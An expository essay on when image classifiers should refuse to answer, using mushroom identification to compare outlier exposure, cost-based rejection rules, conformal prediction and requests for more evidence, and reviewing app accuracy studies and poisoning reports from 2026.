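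The cut-and-paste version raised the share of unlisted cars rejected from 56% to 69%, and both versions improved accuracy on the known classes by about a percentage point. But the bird classifier still accepted nearly three quarters of unlisted birds. Training on images that blend an edible mushroom with a bicycle can make a network more cautious, but it can't teach the network that a cup at the base of the stalk matters.

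Other methods generate artificial outliers. One early approach used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, and trained the classifier to have low confidence on the generated images. A later method, VOS, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each known class and draws outliers from it. Zhang and colleagues doubt that real features follow such distributions when there are many classes, and cite evidence that VOS already struggles with 100 classes. Other methods train on distorted versions of the training images, but Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that these fail on certain sets of unknown images.

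Generated outliers are attractive because nobody has to collect them. But a generator trained only on edible species has no information about which of the strange mushrooms it produces exist in nature, or which are poisonous.

### Giving the lookalike its own label

When developers have photographs of death caps, they can also add the death cap to the list as an ordinary class. Suppose the find with a 9.5% chance of being deadly is certainly either species A or a death cap. An ideal classifier with a death cap class gives 90.5% for A and 9.5% for the death cap. An ideal classifier with a reject class gives the same numbers but assigns the 9.5% to the reject class, so a user does not learn whether the alternative is a death cap or something harmless.

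Outlier exposure hides more because its outputs must still sum to 100% over the three edible species. It divides the 9.5% probability of a lookalike equally among them and reports about 94% for A, so the remaining 6% looks like doubt between edible species. A system that weighs the harm of each error to decide when to refuse needs the 9.5%.

A separate label also changes what the network has to learn. If death caps make up 1% of a large pool of outliers, a network can classify most of the pool correctly without learning to tell a death cap from species A. With a death cap class, every confusion between the two adds to the training loss.

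Some designs fall between a single reject class and a label for every lookalike. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) review methods with several outlier classes, as well as hierarchical outlier detection, which uses rare classes as stand-ins for unknown ones. Their own system has a separate component trained only to tell outliers from known medical images. They report that the system reduced false acceptance by 8% for retinal images, 13% for skin lesions and 37% for tissue samples compared with earlier methods. They also warn that outlier exposure can use up capacity that a network needs to learn fine distinctions between its rarer known classes.

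### Rare lookalikes and incomplete lists

One objection is that lookalikes are too rare to learn from. Developers can partly fix this by showing the network lookalikes more often in training than they occur in the wild, then correcting its estimates for the true ratio of lookalikes to edible mushrooms. If the network sees equal numbers of both, it gives the find above a 67% chance of being deadly, or odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the true ratio, 5/95, brings the chance back to 9.5%. But developers need to know that ratio, which changes with place and season. Showing the network the same ten photographs of death caps a thousand times also doesn't teach it how other death caps might look.

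A list of lookalikes will also never be complete. Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, describes this problem in the large antennas that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. An antenna can fail in thousands of ways. Each is very unlikely, but there is a significant chance that at least one will occur, and nobody can model them all. Smyth modeled the common faults individually and added an "unknown" state with a constant probability density over a limited range of sensor readings. When Smyth left known faults out of training and then tested the system on them, it classified them as unknown every time.

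Smyth called the choice of a density for unknown data "basically ill-posed", but noted that choosing a rejection threshold directly is also problematic. The antenna results are the best evidence here that a crude assumption can be enough. But Smyth's model of normal and unknown readings used the two measurements most sensitive to changes in the system, and a photograph of a mushroom may not provide any measurement that distinguishes a lookalike as clearly.

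An incomplete list can still remove much of the risk. Suppose the 5% of finds that are deadly consists of 4% death caps, which the developers modeled, and 1% of a species unknown to them, both with a density of 0.4. The system would estimate the danger at 7.8% instead of 9.5%, which is too low but far more useful than zero, because the death cap accounts for most of the danger. The list gives no protection in a wood where the only deadly species is the unlisted one, and Palechor and colleagues' results suggest that training on death caps may help little with a new species.

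Scott and Blanchard offer a way to learn about lookalikes without listing them. Developers take one set of confirmed photographs of the edible species and a second set of unlabeled photographs from users, and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If a share π of the second set is unknown, the ratio of the two densities is

p_users(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π × p_out(x) / p_in(x).

This ranks inputs in the same order as the true likelihood ratio. With π at 5%, the typical find above scores 1.05 and the slug-eaten one 0.96, so the more dangerous find now ranks as more suspicious, without any labeled lookalikes. A lone death cap among edible mushrooms would go unnoticed, but many death caps would make a particular appearance more common in the users' photographs than edible species alone would.

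The difference between 1.05 and 0.96 is small, and it shrinks as lookalikes become rarer. In Scott and Blanchard's analysis, errors in learning to separate the two sets can grow by a factor of 1/π, or 20 in this case. The method also requires the edible mushrooms in both sets to look alike. If experts took the confirmed photographs with good cameras and users took theirs with phones, the classifier could separate the sets by image quality without learning anything about death caps.

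## The view that the cost of errors should decide when to refuse

On the third view, the system estimates how likely each possibility is, calculates the expected harm of each answer it could give, and chooses the one with the lowest expected harm. Refusing is one of those answers and has its own expected harm.

### Chow's rule and Elkan's rule

The idea comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of worn or smudged print as a problem in decision theory, with weights fixed in advance for the consequences of each decision. In the simplest case, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and refusing costs c. If p(k | x) is the probability of class k given the input x, naming the most probable class has an expected cost of 1 minus its probability. The system should therefore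 refuse when

max p(k | x) ≤ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule. If c is 0.2, the system answers only when its top probability is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether the probability is above 80%. The cost of refusing can also vary by input, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows. For example, declining to name a mushroom is worse if someone has already eaten it.

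Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed how to calculate a system's error rate from its refusals alone. Suppose that raising c from 0.20 to 0.21 makes the system answer another 1% of inputs. About a fifth of those answers will be wrong, which adds 0.2 percentage points of error. If the probabilities are right, adding up such steps gives the total error rate without anyone checking an answer. For an app that is 98% confident in wrong answers about death caps, the same calculation would give a misleadingly low error rate.

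Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general rule for errors that differ in cost. If C(i, j) is the cost of answer i when the truth is j, the system should choose the answer i that minimizes

Σ p(j | x) × C(i, j),

where the sum runs over all possible truths j. The best answer need not be the most probable one. A bank, in Elkan's example, can be right to block a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan recommends training the classifier on the data as they are and applying the costs afterward to its probabilities. Changing the costs then requires no new training.

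In an illustrative example of a foraging app, a lost meal has a cost of 1, and the trouble of taking the mushroom to an expert has a cost of 0.3. The chance that the mushroom is poisonous is p. The organizers of a mushroom-identification contest and researchers in dermatology have set their own costs.

| Answer | Cost if edible | Cost if poisonous | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Edible" | 0 | 100 | 100p |
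| "Poisonous" | 1 | 0 | 1 − p |
| Refuse | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If p is the probability that the mushroom is poisonous, "edible" has the lowest expected cost when p is below 0.003, "poisonous" has the lowest when p is above 0.7, and the app should refuse in between. Under Chow's rule with the same cost of refusing, the app would call a mushroom edible at p = 0.25 because it would be 75% sure, even though the expected cost of that answer is 25. If the app could not refuse, it would switch from "edible" to "poisonous" at p = 1/101, or about 0.01, under Elkan's rule. Being able to refuse makes the app about three times as strict about calling a mushroom edible, and it no longer has to call one poisonous on a 1% chance.

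### One unlisted specimen in fifty

Suppose the app's list includes both edible and poisonous species, and for some photograph its probabilities give p = 0.001. The expected cost of "edible" is 0.1, so that is the app's answer. But suppose that one in fifty specimens that look like this belongs to a poisonous species missing from the list. The true chance of poison is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021.

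The expected cost of "edible" is really 2.1, seven times the cost of refusing. The mistake was to use 0.001, the chance of poison *given that* the species is on the list, as the overall chance of poison. The costs in the table were fine.

The higher the cost developers assign to poisoning, the more the right answer depends on species that the app doesn't model. At p = 0.001, refusing has the lower expected cost once unlisted poisonous species make up more than about one in 500 specimens with this appearance. If calling a poisonous mushroom edible cost 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for "edible" would fall to 0.0003. Even for a photograph with no risk from listed species, refusing would then be better once unlisted poisonous species made up more than one in 3,333 specimens.

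Developers could add a flat 2% to every estimate of p to allow for unlisted species. The expected cost of "edible" would then always be at least 2, so the app would never approve a mushroom. It could approve some only if there were evidence that they warrant a smaller allowance than others. The costs of errors don't provide that evidence, so this view depends on one of the other views to provide it.

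### Selective classification

It is hard to assign a cost to a death, so many researchers limit the error rate instead. Chow had also considered this, as the problem of making the fewest errors for a given rate of refusal. A selective classifier answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold. Its selective risk is the error rate among the answers it gives. Plotting this risk against coverage produces the risk–coverage curve, which *ShiftGuard* (2026) traces to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener. Geifman and El-Yaniv later applied the approach to deep networks, ranking inputs by softmax confidence.

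Among the five photographs in the first section's table, a death cap had the second-highest confidence and a shoe the lowest. If the system names the other three correctly, its risk goes from 0% to 50%, 33%, 25% and finally 40% as the threshold falls and it answers one more photograph at a time. If the developers test it only on the three photographs from known classes, the risk is zero at every level of coverage.

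Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with that of a perfect ordering, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. With a perfect ordering, the system in this example would answer 60% of the photographs without error, but its actual accuracy at that coverage is 67%. They attribute such gaps to ambiguous inputs, a limited classifier, poor ordering, small samples and practical problems such as a change in the data. Here the cause is the ordering, because the death cap ranks above two edible mushrooms.

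Geifman and El-Yaniv also proposed a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on selective risk. If a system with a fixed threshold answers 1,000 calibration photographs (labeled examples set aside from training) without an error, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar inputs is below 0.3%. The 0.003 threshold requires this kind of evidence, but the guarantee applies only to inputs from the same source as the calibration photographs. If those photographs show only listed species, it doesn't cover unlisted ones.

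Abstention can help even when the test data come from a different source than the training data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes PQ learning, named after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. If Q is arbitrary, no method can guarantee good answers on every input without further assumptions, but a method that can abstain can avoid answering on inputs about which P provides no information. PQ learning assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same. A death cap that produces the same features as species A breaks this assumption, because those features no longer have a single correct label.

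### Calibration on known classes

The cost rule depends on the exact values of the app's probabilities, but calibrating them on listed species leaves out the risk from unlisted ones. Suppose 10,000 specimens look like the one in the example. Of these, 9,800 belong to listed species, and about ten of those specimens are poisonous. The other 200 belong to the unlisted poisonous species. Developers who check the app only against listed species never see these 200. They find about ten poisonous specimens in 9,800, so the app's estimate of 0.001 is well calibrated for the specimens they check.

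One common method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number. Dividing the logits 6, 2 and 1 by 2 lowers the probability of species A from 98% to 82%, whether those logits came from an edible mushroom or a death cap. Rabanser and Papernot show that calibration that only rescales the confidence score has little effect on the selective classification gap, because it rarely changes the order in which the system refuses inputs.

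Calibrating on a random sample of users' finds, all identified by experts, would correct the estimate. It would show that about 21 in every 1,000 finds with this appearance are poisonous, and the app would learn to refuse any find that looks like this. Nobody would have to list the dangerous species in advance. But the sample must include many finds of each appearance that the app might approve, and the sampling would have to be repeated wherever the local mushrooms differ.

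### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, returns a set of classes instead of a single one. The developer chooses an error level α, and the set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the method as a way to build on an existing model, so the guarantee still holds with a poor classifier, but the sets are large.

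Suppose the developers have 99 calibration photographs. They give each a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class. For a new photograph, they try each class y in turn and compute

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration photographs at least as strange) / 100.

The set contains every class for which p(y) is above α. At α = 10%, a class is included if at least ten of the 99 calibration photographs are at least as strange as the new one would be under that label. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new photograph was equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence of calibration photographs. The score of the true class is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the set omits that class at most 10% of the time.

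If the classifier labels a photograph of a death cap as species A with 98% confidence, the photograph's strangeness under that label is only 0.02. The prediction set will contain species A alone if at least ten calibration photographs are at least that strange and too few are strange enough to keep B or C. The guarantee does not apply because the calibration photographs show listed species and are not exchangeable with a photograph of a death cap.

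Besides exchangeability, the guarantee requires a complete list of labels. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that if the next input has probability u of belonging to an unseen class, the set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α − u and at most 1 − u. If one specimen in fifty belongs to an unlisted poisonous species, the set misses the true class for every such specimen, so no choice of α can raise that probability above 98%. In one of the paper's examples, u is one half, and a method with a nominal 90% guarantee includes the true class at most 50% of the time.

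*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) measured the problem on spectra of exploding stars and other short-lived events in the sky. At an error level of α = 10%, the method returned a single class, necessarily a wrong one, for 77.5% of the spectra from unknown classes. Raising α to 20% gave a more useful warning because the sets of predicted classes shrank, and 40% of the unknown spectra produced an empty set, a strong sign that none of the known classes fit.

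Some systems refuse when the set of possible classes is large. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested this rule on models that match images with text, after the data had changed. When the models deferred on every set with more than five classes, the remaining sets contained the true class 88% to 90% of the time, but the models answered only 47% to 74% of inputs. The rule would still accept a lookalike whose set contains a single wrong class.

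Even for listed species, the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. If death caps are on the list and make up 2% of finds, the sets could omit the correct label for every death cap and still reach 90% overall. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) notes that the sets most often omit rare classes, which are often the most important ones in diagnosis and the study of wildlife. Separate thresholds for each class would fix this, but they require calibration examples of each. For classes without examples, the paper predicts a threshold from a description of the class, but the class must still be on the list.

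#### A label for species nobody has seen

Xie and colleagues add a placeholder label, which they call a joker, for any class that has not appeared before. To decide when to include it, they use an idea from Good and Turing, who estimated the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species as the share of specimens whose species has appeared exactly once. If experts identify 1,000 finds and 20 are the only specimens of their species, the chance that the next find is a new species is about 2%.

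The method can omit the joker for a photograph that looks familiar enough. It counts how many of the 20 one-off specimens look at least as much like the well-represented species as the new photograph does, adds 1 and divides by 1,001. It may omit the joker only when that count is two or less, to ensure that at most 0.3% of all finds are new species without a joker. In a test on photographs of celebrities, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of its 80% target when the sample was small and new faces were common, while the version with the joker met it.

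This guarantee covers species that nobody has listed, so it is the best result for the cost-based view. But the method does learn from examples of rare species, because it uses the one-off specimens as stand-ins for unseen lookalikes. If rare species often resemble common edible ones, the joker will appear in most sets and the app will mostly refuse. The guarantee is also an average over all finds, so it does not limit the danger for finds with a particular appearance, such as the one where one specimen in fifty belongs to an unlisted species.

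### A joint rule for ambiguous and unknown inputs

An app should refuse both when it cannot choose between listed species and when the mushroom may belong to none of them. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for handling both. Let c_in be the cost of refusing an input from a known class, c_out the cost of answering on an unknown one, and 1 − c_in − c_out the cost of confusing two known classes. With p_in and p_out as the densities of known and unknown inputs, the system should refuse when

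(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − max p(k | x, known)) + c_out × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in.

The left side is the expected cost of answering and the right side the cost of refusing, both relative to the density of known inputs. The costs account for how often unknown inputs occur. If c_out is zero, only doubt between known classes matters, and the formula becomes a version of Chow's rule. If confusing known classes has zero cost, the system refuses whenever the likelihood ratio p_out / p_in exceeds a threshold. The table applies the rule with c_in and c_out both set to 0.1.

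| Photograph | Top probability | p_out / p_in | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear specimen of A | 98% | 0.02 | 0.018 | Answer |
| Faded specimen of A or B | 51% | 0.02 | 0.394 | Refuse |
| Lookalike of A | 98% | 2 | 0.216 | Refuse |

Chow's rule alone would treat the clear specimen and the lookalike the same, because both have a top probability of 98%. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that a threshold on softmax confidence can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions when a class is missing. For example, if a photograph fits three listed species equally well, the softmax gives each a probability of one third, whether the chance of an unlisted species is 1% or 99%.

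The joint rule requires an estimate of the likelihood ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues tried replacing the ratio with scores computed from known classes alone, and learning it from an unlabeled mixture of known and unknown images. They measured the area under a risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, and counted accepting an unknown image as three times as bad as misclassifying a known one. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and house numbers as the unknown ones, the rule scored 0.204 using the residual, compared with 0.318 for softmax confidence.

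The learned ratio often did best when the mixture contained the same kind of unknown images as the test, but scores from the known classes alone often did better when the kinds differed. With ImageNet as the known classes, the rule with the residual beat every alternative on five of eight sets of unknowns. On ImageNet-O, which researchers built from images that fool ImageNet classifiers, it scored 0.378, worse than softmax confidence at 0.325. The formula is optimal only if the ratio is correct, and the ratio is hardest to estimate for images that resemble the known classes.

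### Estimating how common unknown classes are

Applying a cost rule also requires knowing how common unknown inputs are, and unlabeled photographs from users are not enough to determine this. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows why. If 98% of users' photographs show edible species and 2% show a lookalike, the same photographs are equally consistent with 49% showing edible species and 51% showing a new class, most of whose members look exactly like edible species. Scott and Blanchard's method, which compares users' photographs with confirmed ones, therefore gives a ranking but not a probability. It gave the typical find in the previous section a score of 1.05, which implies a 9.5% chance of danger only if 5% of finds are already known to be lookalikes.

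Liu and colleagues get around this by assuming that the density of each class, including the new one, equals the density of a reference class multiplied by exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x)), where φ(x) is a chosen list of features and the method estimates the numbers α_k and β_k for each class. Under mild further conditions, the unlabeled photographs then determine the new class's share, even if it overlaps with the known classes. This makes it possible to model a lookalike without labeled examples of it, but without labeled death caps it is hard to check whether they fit the formula. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, methods that took the class shares as given classified much worse when those shares were wrong.

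Their method also assumes that the known classes look the same in the training data and in use. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that when the known classes change too, as they might if edible mushrooms look different in a wet year, conditions that earlier work used to identify a new class are no longer sufficient.

In *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) assume in advance that half of all inputs to their systems, which recognize individual people or whales, come from individuals not on file. If the system gives a name, their score adds the chance that the individual is unknown to the chance that it is a different known one. If the system refuses, the score uses the chance that the individual is known. With equal weights, these terms give the probability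 that the decision is wrong, as in Chow's rule. A further term flags refusals that may be due to a poor photograph.

They then tuned the weights on validation data. On whales, at a threshold that accepted 20% of unknown individuals, the tuned weights scored 0.94 and equal weights scored 0.70, where 0 means setting aside decisions at random and 1 means setting aside the wrong ones first. But they chose the weights to improve a measure of accuracy, so the weights do not reflect the harm each error causes.

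Erlygin and colleagues also assume that unknown individuals are spread evenly over the feature space, much like the constant density in the previous section. If 5% of finds are lookalikes, a constant density of 0.01 would put the expected cost of calling that section's typical find "edible" at 0.26. This is just low enough for the app to approve the mushroom, although the true expected cost is 9.5. If the app assumed that half of all finds were unknown, it would refuse that mushroom, but it would also refuse any mushroom whose density under the edible species was less than about 16 times that of the typical find.

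## The view that a photograph should not settle the question

The calculations so far cover what a system should conclude from a photograph. Mycologists, poison centers and doctors object to starting from a photograph because it often lacks the evidence that separates an edible species from a deadly one. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, lists some of what a photograph leaves out: the mushroom's smell, the firmness of its flesh, the exact color of its gills and any cup hidden under the leaf litter.

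The death cap's cup stays in the ground if a forager cuts the stalk instead of digging the mushroom up. Taking a spore print means leaving the cap on paper, gills down, for several hours. The death cap's smell turns sickly as the mushroom ages.

### Two species with the same photograph

Suppose again that 5% of the finds in a wood belong to a deadly lookalike and the rest to an edible species. If a photograph has the same density d under both, d cancels in Bayes' rule:

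0.05 × d / (0.05 × d + 0.95 × d) = 5%.

Even a perfect model of the lookalike, trained on a million photographs of it, would put the chance that the forager has found the lookalike at 5%, the same as before the photograph. That is far above the previous section's 0.3% limit for answering "edible", so the app should refuse to answer, and more training on such photographs would not change that.

Doctors face the same limit when they examine skin. Some early melanomas look like harmless moles, so a dermatologist who suspects one removes the lesion, and a pathologist makes the diagnosis by examining cells from below the surface under a microscope. Developers can use biopsy results to label their training photographs, but a classifier in use has only the photograph.

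Few pairs of species look identical in every photograph, and a network may detect differences that a forager overlooks. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the missing evidence matters in practice.

### Tests of mushroom apps

*A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) tested three apps on 78 specimens that people had sent to the poison center and botanic gardens of Victoria, Australia, in 2020 and 2021. Three researchers tested each app independently, and an expert mycologist confirmed the species. The table shows how often each app gave the correct name.

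| App | All specimens | Poisonous mushrooms | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The 95% confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's overall score runs from 0% to 100%, so the test gives little evidence about which app is best. The scores also count all wrong names equally, whether an app confuses two poisonous species or gives a death cap the name of an edible one. The researchers concluded that the apps, used alone, were not reliable enough to rule out a poisonous mushroom.

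A newer study in *npj Science of Food* tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. According to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, the best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy fell sharply when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, when the light was poor, and when the mushroom was still a button or had been cleaned for cooking.

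The best and worst tools had the same photographs, so missing information can't explain the gap between them. Six in seven of the photographs evidently contained enough information to name the species. The rest may have lacked it, or the best tool may have failed to use it.

At the Paris poison center, researchers ran photographs from worried callers through two apps. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, a French newspaper for pharmacists, reported before the study was complete that the apps named the wrong species more than half the time. This error rate applies to people who fear they have poisoned themselves, who most need a correct answer. It may not apply to ordinary use, because these callers probably send in more dangerous species than a typical forager photographs.

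### The poisonings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, a family of three from Wuhan, China, picked mushrooms in the hills outside the city. A parent claimed years of experience but, to be safe, checked photographs of the mushrooms with an AI tool. The tool gave no warning that the mushrooms were poisonous, and all three fell ill after eating them. *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (People's Daily Health, 2026) described the child as a four-year-old girl in the headline and a nine-year-old boy in the text. The child's liver enzymes rose overnight from 1.5 to 10 times the normal level, and eventually to more than 100 times. Doctors filtered the child's blood and replaced the plasma, and the enzymes began to fall on the third day.

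The family ate the mushrooms after a check that raised no alarm. But the article does not name the tool or the species, or describe the photograph, so readers cannot tell whether the photograph lacked the deciding evidence or the tool missed it. A confident picker might have eaten the mushrooms even without a check.

French specialists who monitor poisonings warned that autumn of a jump in mushroom cases and suspected that people were using AI to identify species, according to Yang's *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (2026), published by the news outlet Rapporteur. Leduc reports that the Bordeaux poison center recorded 211 mushroom poisonings in October 2026, compared with 74 in October 2025. Service Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026) reported nearly 500 cases nationally in September.

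Leduc's headline attributes the poisonings to AI, but the article doesn't report how many of the 211 people had used an app. A good year for mushrooms would also raise the number of poisonings, and a greater readiness to call would raise the number reported. Calls of all kinds to the Bordeaux center were already up 51% in July and August, before the main mushroom season. If reports of mushroom poisoning had grown at the same rate, the October figure would have been about 112, so a greater readiness to call could explain only part of the increase. To measure AI's share, the center would have to ask each patient whether they had used an AI tool, what answer it gave and whether they would have eaten the mushroom without it.

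### Asking for more evidence

If an app only refuses to identify a mushroom, the forager gets no new information. The app could instead ask the forager to dig up the whole mushroom and photograph the base of the stalk.

Suppose the new photograph shows a cup for 99% of death caps and appears to show one for 1% of edible specimens. (These figures are invented.) If the app starts from a 5% chance of a death cap and the photograph shows no cup, the chance falls to

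0.05 × 0.01 / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05%.

The app can now approve the mushroom. If the photograph does show a cup, the chance rises to 84% and the best answer is "poisonous". With the previous section's losses, the expected loss of this procedure is about 0.06, compared with 0.3 for refusing immediately. Asking is worthwhile as long as digging and taking another picture adds a loss of less than 0.24.

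The result depends heavily on how reliable the new evidence is. If foragers leave the cup in the ground for one death cap in ten, a photograph without a cup reduces the danger only to 0.5%, and the app should still refuse.

The right request also depends on the suspected lookalike. *Mushroom picking*, a notice from the French food safety agency ANSES, warns that people can mistake the death cap for a parasol mushroom. A spore print would not separate these two, since both leave white prints, but it would separate a death cap from a field mushroom, whose print is dark brown. An app therefore needs some knowledge of lookalikes to ask a useful question, though a field guide's description could supply it without any training photographs. Habitat can also help by changing the 5%, since a death cap is more likely under an oak than in an open pasture.

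Poison centers also use photographs, but they ask for particular ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported one center's advice that anyone who decides to eat a wild mushroom should first photograph the top and bottom of the cap, the stem and the base. *The identification of mushrooms from pictures* (Moens, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2022), a Belgian and French comparison, had a mycologist identify mushrooms from pictures taken by victims or bystanders, then tried an online tool on the same pictures. The experts therefore object mainly to relying on whatever picture a forager happens to take.

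More photographs do not help much if the system can't identify the most reliable one. Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Picking the Right Image to Classify*, using six collections of skin images with several pictures of each case. They added a simple classifier to each of nine existing networks. On average, two images of the same case led to different predictions half the time.

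Gröger and colleagues measured performance with weighted F1, a score that combines how many cases of each disease a system finds with how often its diagnoses of that disease are correct. Choosing a correctly classified image whenever one existed would have raised the score by about 20 points over choosing at random, but that requires knowing the diagnosis in advance. The best practical method, which combined the classifier's confidence with a measure of how typical the image was, gained only 4.4 points, the same as averaging the predictions for all the images. In one collection, with a close-up, an angled view and a distant view of each lesion, 59% of cases had no image that the system classified correctly, so no way of choosing among the three would have helped.

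### Sending the user to an expert

An expert with the mushroom in hand can smell it, cut it and look for a cup. In French-speaking Switzerland, nearly 70 official sites check foragers' mushrooms for free, according to CERN's *Beware of the Risk of Poisoning*. ANSES recommends that French foragers take their harvest to a pharmacist or a mycology association if they have any doubt. France's health ministry has advised against recognition apps since 2019. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry declined to vet the apps because that would give them official credibility.

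Defenders of the apps reply that there are too few experts. In late 2026, French poison centers struggled to handle callers referred by AI tools. In *Manger du moisi, c'est grave?* (2026), an AFP report published by Noovo Info, the head of the Paris center, Jérôme Langrand, said that activity had at times more than doubled since July 23, when Google introduced AI summaries of search results. Callers asked whether they could eat a yogurt one day past its date or a salad that had contained a slug. In at least half the calls, they said they had consulted Google, ChatGPT or a similar tool, and some said its answer had frightened them and given them the number to call.

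The evidence that AI played a part is stronger here than for the mushroom poisonings, because the callers described what they had done. Calls to the center in Marseille were recently up 140%. It receives 40 an hour in the evening and has one person on duty at night. Emergency doctors use the same line when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. An app that refers every user to an expert can therefore put other people at risk, and the figure of 0.3 for refusing does not include that risk.

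The case for identifying species from photographs is stronger for snakebite than for foraging. A forager who gets no answer loses a meal, but a doctor treating a bite may need to know the species to choose an antivenom, and many clinics have no snake expert to ask. A tool that refused every photograph would not help that doctor. In principle, the doctor could consider a tool's suggestion alongside the patient's symptoms, and keep the patient under observation whatever the tool suggested.

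Existing apps are far from providing this benefit. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms* (2026), a review of snakebite tools, found 17 apps that accept photographs for identification. Thirteen claimed to use AI and only two relied on experts. One app's developers claimed an accuracy of more than 100%. The reviewers tested several apps with 24 photographs. One app returned no results. Another identified two snakes correctly, wrongly labeled ten as nonvenomous, gave the wrong venomous species for seven and detected no snake in the other five. A bitten person who wrongly believed that the snake was nonvenomous because of the app might not go to a hospital.

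### Whether users heed warnings

An app's refusal to identify a mushroom protects only users who then don't eat it. With a 5% chance of poison and a cost of 100 for eating a poisonous mushroom, each user who eats it after a refusal has an expected cost of 5. If one user in ten does so, the average cost of refusing rises from 0.3 to about 0.8. If more than about one in seven do, and no one eats a mushroom the app calls poisonous, the cost rule would make the app call this one poisonous although it is 95% likely to be edible. Users who found out how often that answer was wrong would have good reason to stop obeying it.

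There is little evidence on what people do in practice. OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, describes a user who suffered acute kidney failure after consulting the AI tool Doubao and eating a toxic mushroom despite the tool's explicit warnings. Gilbert Bonthoux, a retired pharmacist who belongs to a network linking poison centers with mycologists, told Le Quotidien du Pharmacien that apps generally display an error percentage but the public does not always take it into account. The Sentinel-Times describes the opposite problem, in which apps reduce a ranked list of probabilities to a single name without showing the uncertainty.

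Reassurance may also affect what people do after a meal. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (2026), a clinical review, warns that apps can delay a visit to the doctor and recommends them only as auxiliary or educational tools. Delay is especially dangerous with the death cap's toxins, because the vomiting can stop for a day or two while the liver damage continues. The Wuhan child's parents initially hoped for the best and did not have the child admitted to the hospital, but the account does not link that decision to the AI tool's answer.

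The calls about yogurt and slugs suggest that many people do act on a warning, at least when that takes only a phone call. None of these accounts measures what share of users heed warnings, and that share can't be calculated from poison centers' records, because a forager who reads a warning and throws the mushroom away has no reason to call.

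## Does a stronger classifier still accept close relatives of what it knows?

If learning the target classes well is enough for safe identification, a more accurate classifier should also be better at rejecting their closest relatives. People who want lookalikes in the training data expect rejection to stop improving once telling the known classes apart requires no finer distinctions. A fair test needs unknown classes at measured distances from the known ones, and a network that was never trained on those unknown classes. Many networks don't meet the second condition because they are first trained on ImageNet, which contains animals later used as "unknown" species.

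Lang and colleagues built such a test, iNat2021-OSR, from photographs of 10,000 species. They trained networks from scratch on either 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species. For each unlisted species, they counted the steps up the tree of life to the smallest group that also contains a listed species. An unlisted bird one step away shares a genus with a listed one, a bird four steps away belongs to an unlisted order, and plants and fungi are seven steps away.

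At one step, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. A random unlisted bird from a familiar genus therefore outscored a random listed bird about a third of the time. AUROC generally rose with distance, although plants and fungi were harder to reject than the more distant animals, possibly because plants fill the background of many training photographs.

Lang and colleagues attribute the failures at one step to the familiarity trap, in which a network confidently mistakes an unlisted class for a listed one with nearly the same features, such as one warbler for another. In many other tasks, a new class is easier to handle when it resembles the training data.

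Steps on the tree are only a proxy for how alike two species look. The death cap and the field mushroom are three steps apart, in different families of the same order, yet people confuse them. A low error rate at three steps would not protect a forager if the few errors were on death caps.

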